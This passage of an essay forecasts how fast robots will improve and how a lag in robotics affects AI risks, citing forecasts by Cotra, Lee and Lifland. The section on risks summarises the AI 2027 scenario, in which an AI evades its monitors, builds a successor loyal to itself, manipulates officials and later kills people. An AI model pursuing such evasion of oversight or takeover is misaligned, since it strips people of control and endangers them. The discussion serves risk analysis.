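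Some forecasts have instead been too pessimistic about robots. In *AI and robots in 2025*, the consultancy Oxford Economics reviewed its earlier robot forecast and concluded that it had underestimated how quickly advanced AI would improve robots. Its examples include hanging T-shirts on coat hangers and making pizza dough. The designer of the Robot Olympics also expected robots to take longer to manage his tasks than they did.

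In these few cases, forecasters have sometimes been too pessimistic about what a robot can do in a trial, but they have usually been too optimistic about how soon people will buy and use robots in large numbers. A forecaster who sees a surprising demonstration should therefore move up the expected date for trials by more than the date for widespread use.

### Which risks have to wait for robots

Cotra is interested in self-sufficient AI partly because she thinks AI systems would need to be self-sufficient to wipe out humanity. An AI that still depended on people to run its power stations and replace its chips would soon stop working if it killed them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* uses the same reasoning to explain why the scenario's AI moves against people only around 2030, once it has automated enough of the economy to survive alone. Slower progress in robotics would push that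 date back.

A lag in robotics would not delay the loss of human control in *AI 2027*. The AI in that scenario gains control by lobbying officials, giving them good advice, defeating the systems that monitor it and designing a successor loyal to itself. *AI 2027* puts the last month in which people had "any plausible chance of exercising control over their own future" at around December 2027, before the robot factories exist. If useful robots came ten years later, the AI would kill people in 2040 instead of 2030, but they would still have lost control in 2027.

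The extra years could still help, because an AI that depends on people has to keep them alive and cooperative, and they can cut off its power. The scenario's AI decides against an open coup in December 2027 partly for that reason. But the delay protects people only if they notice the danger and are willing to act, and in the scenario almost everyone trusts the AI by then.

#### Human hands

AI can also do physical work through people. The definition of "powerful AI" in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* includes giving directions to people, ordering materials and running experiments. None of this needs a robot, although the AI may have to wait for physical results.

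Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them cheaply. He doubts people would put up with it, and thinks the AI would need tens of millions of them, because mines, forests and telephone poles are spread around the world and each needs someone nearby for the 1% of a job that machines can't do. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough if millions of machines did most of the work. At that point, she says, an AI could rely on people who had been coerced or had willingly changed sides.

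The robot lag offers almost no protection against a single dangerous project, because a few people following an AI's instructions in a laboratory could do great harm even if they couldn't sustain an economy.

#### Weapons and factories

The use and manufacture of military robots need separate forecasts. A drone mostly has to fly and avoid touching things, and even Goldberg accepts that simulation works well for flying robots, so the lag for drones is probably short. Building drones in factories without human workers requires robots to handle parts, insert connectors and repair machines, tasks where simulated scores are least reliable.

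| Risk | Needs capable robots? | Effect of a long lag |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No | None |
| Manipulation, and loss of control over AI systems | No | None on the date, but more time to respond |
| Harm through people who follow an AI's instructions | No | None |
| Autonomous drones | Yes, but with little handling of objects | Small delay |
| Industrial or military build-up without human workers | Yes | Long delay |
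| AI that can survive without people | Yes, throughout mining, power and chip production | Longest delay |

If AI can do most office work in 2028 but robots can't do most physical work until the late 2030s, displaced office workers will look for manual jobs. In *AI 2027*, they move to the new factory zones for very high pay. Manual wages would rise that much only if AI-run businesses needed many more manual workers. Otherwise, the newcomers could push those wages down.

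### Whether AI research could remove the lag

If AI research speeds up as much as Lifland and colleagues expect, past rates of progress in robotics may be a poor guide to future progress. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on an AI safety podcast, explains how the scenario accounted for such a speed-up in software. The team estimated how long people alone would take to get from one milestone to the next, then divided by how much AI would speed up the work. In Lifland's example, a step that would take people three years takes about seven months with a fivefold speed-up.

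Someone who expects the lag to collapse would apply the same method to robots. AI researchers could design better policies and correct simulators' errors, so robots would need fewer slow physical trials. Pretraining on recordings of people has already helped Figure's robots greatly in unfamiliar homes, and general-purpose models have recently improved about as fast on real arms as the best policies have in simulation. Once the robots were good enough, factories could switch to making them, as they switched to making weapons in wartime.

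Forecasts depend heavily on whether hardware or software is the main limit on today's robots. Cotra thinks software is the bigger problem, and Chen and colleagues' RoboDojo tests support her. Expert operators controlling the physical robots completed every attempt, while the best policy succeeded 12.8% of the time. The arms and grippers were therefore adequate for those tasks, and better software could in principle close nearly the whole gap. The tests are weaker evidence about harder work, because the tasks were done at a fixed station and lasted only minutes, too short for parts to wear out.

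Some of the work of developing robots can't go faster, however clever the researchers are. Suppose a robot needs ten more years of development at the human pace. The table shows how long that would take if AI could speed up only part of the work.

| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | Rest goes 5 times as fast | Rest goes 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 10 weeks |
| 20% | 3.6 years | 2.2 years |
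| 50% | 6 years | 5.1 years |

If half of the work can't be sped up, making the AI ten times better saves less than a year. Lifland's newer model of AI research has a similar limit. As he recalls it, unlimited coding labor would make research only about 15 times faster, because researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. Robotics experiments also need robots, parts and time.

Which tasks belong in the slow share is debatable. Physical trials probably don't, because a company with 1,000 robots can run 3,000 trials in an hour, and better research judgement reduces the number of trials needed. Wear testing is harder to speed up. If a joint fails after 5,000 hours, the fault takes seven months to appear on a robot running day and night, and four rounds of redesign and testing take more than two years. Engineers can shorten this by overloading the part, but they may then miss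 faults that appear only in normal use, like the ones that Figure and Agility found in their robots.

Lee adds that much industrial knowledge exists only in people's heads. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the chip factories, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this knowledge because the work is valuable, and that a more intelligent AI will learn faster by trial and error. Her first answer is convincing for chip factories, where demand is enormous, but weaker for the thousands of less profitable suppliers that those factories depend on.

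Two other developments could shorten the delay even if robots' hands stay clumsy. Lee himself suggests that cheap, reliable robots could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, such as by adding bigger knobs. Cotra thinks a superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny machines based on biology. Nobody has a good way to estimate how likely that is, so a forecast should assign some probability to a very short delay.

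Faster AI research would probably remove much of the gap that comes from poor control, because control is largely a software problem. Testing for wear, building factories and opening mines would still take several years. A forecast of rapid AI research is therefore a reason to expect a shorter physical delay, but not to expect no delay.

### How to forecast with a lag

Forecasts for digital and physical work should be separate because they depend on different evidence. Lifland and colleagues estimate a 35–65% chance of white-collar automation before 2028, and a stall in robotics would be no reason to lower that estimate.

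For physical work, a range of lags is a better starting point than a single lag. The table estimates when policies will fully succeed in 99% of attempts at chores like BEHAVIOR's, starting from the winner's 48.2% in October 2026. It assumes, as in the earlier worked example, that physical robots trail simulated ones by 1.5 in log-odds, and it applies four of the published rates of progress.

| Pace of progress | 99% in simulation | 99% in real trials |
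|---|---|---|
| Best policy, before June 2026 | mid-2038 | early 2042 |
| Average policy, 2022 to 2026 | mid-2031 | early 2033 |
| BEHAVIOR, 2025 to 2026 | early 2029 | late 2029 |
| Best policy, since June 2026 | late 2027 | spring 2028 |

The fastest pace has lasted only a few months and the slowest ended in June, so the middle two rows are the more useful guide. Real robots may also be further behind on chores than on the short tasks that suggested a gap of 1.5. The dates are for trials in homes like those in the training data. Success in unfamiliar homes would come later, and products later still. Brooks's 2018 forecasts left three years between a laboratory demonstration of delivery robots and their regular use, and nine years between a demonstration of home robots and an affordable product.

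The forecaster can then use the digital forecast to shorten the physical one. Suppose AI makes robotics research three times as fast from the start of 2028. At the average policy's pace, robots would then need 1.7 more years to reach 99% in real trials instead of 5.1, which moves the date from early 2033 to autumn 2029. The time needed for manufacturing and repairs should shrink much less. A forecaster who thinks there is a 50% chance of such a speed-up should keep both dates rather than average them, because the average falls in 2031, a year that neither case predicts.

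Some observations should change these dates.

- **Repeated home trials.** If Figure repeats its three chores in new homes and success rises from 56% to 90% by the end of 2027, the dates for trials should move earlier. If success stays near 56% despite much more data, they should move later.
- **Matched tests.** If researchers run the same policies on the same long chores in simulation and in real homes, the measured gap should replace the assumed 1.5.
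- **Working humanoids.** Lee would expect robots sooner if their numbers rose quickly while repair costs fell, even if their hands were still poor. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people will remain essential.
- **Hands.** Cotra wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which falls as production grows. If not, the physical delay is probably longer than she expects.
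- **Robotics research.** Evidence that AI is speeding up robotics itself, and not only the coding and experiments of AI companies, would justify a much shorter delay.

Cotra also wants researchers to track how many people it takes to keep today's AI systems running, at every stage from mining to chip production. She guesses tens of millions. Specialized machines could reduce that number without any progress in humanoids or on household benchmarks. If it fell to a few thousand, an AI would need very little human help to survive, and a forecaster who watched only robots' benchmark scores would miss the change.
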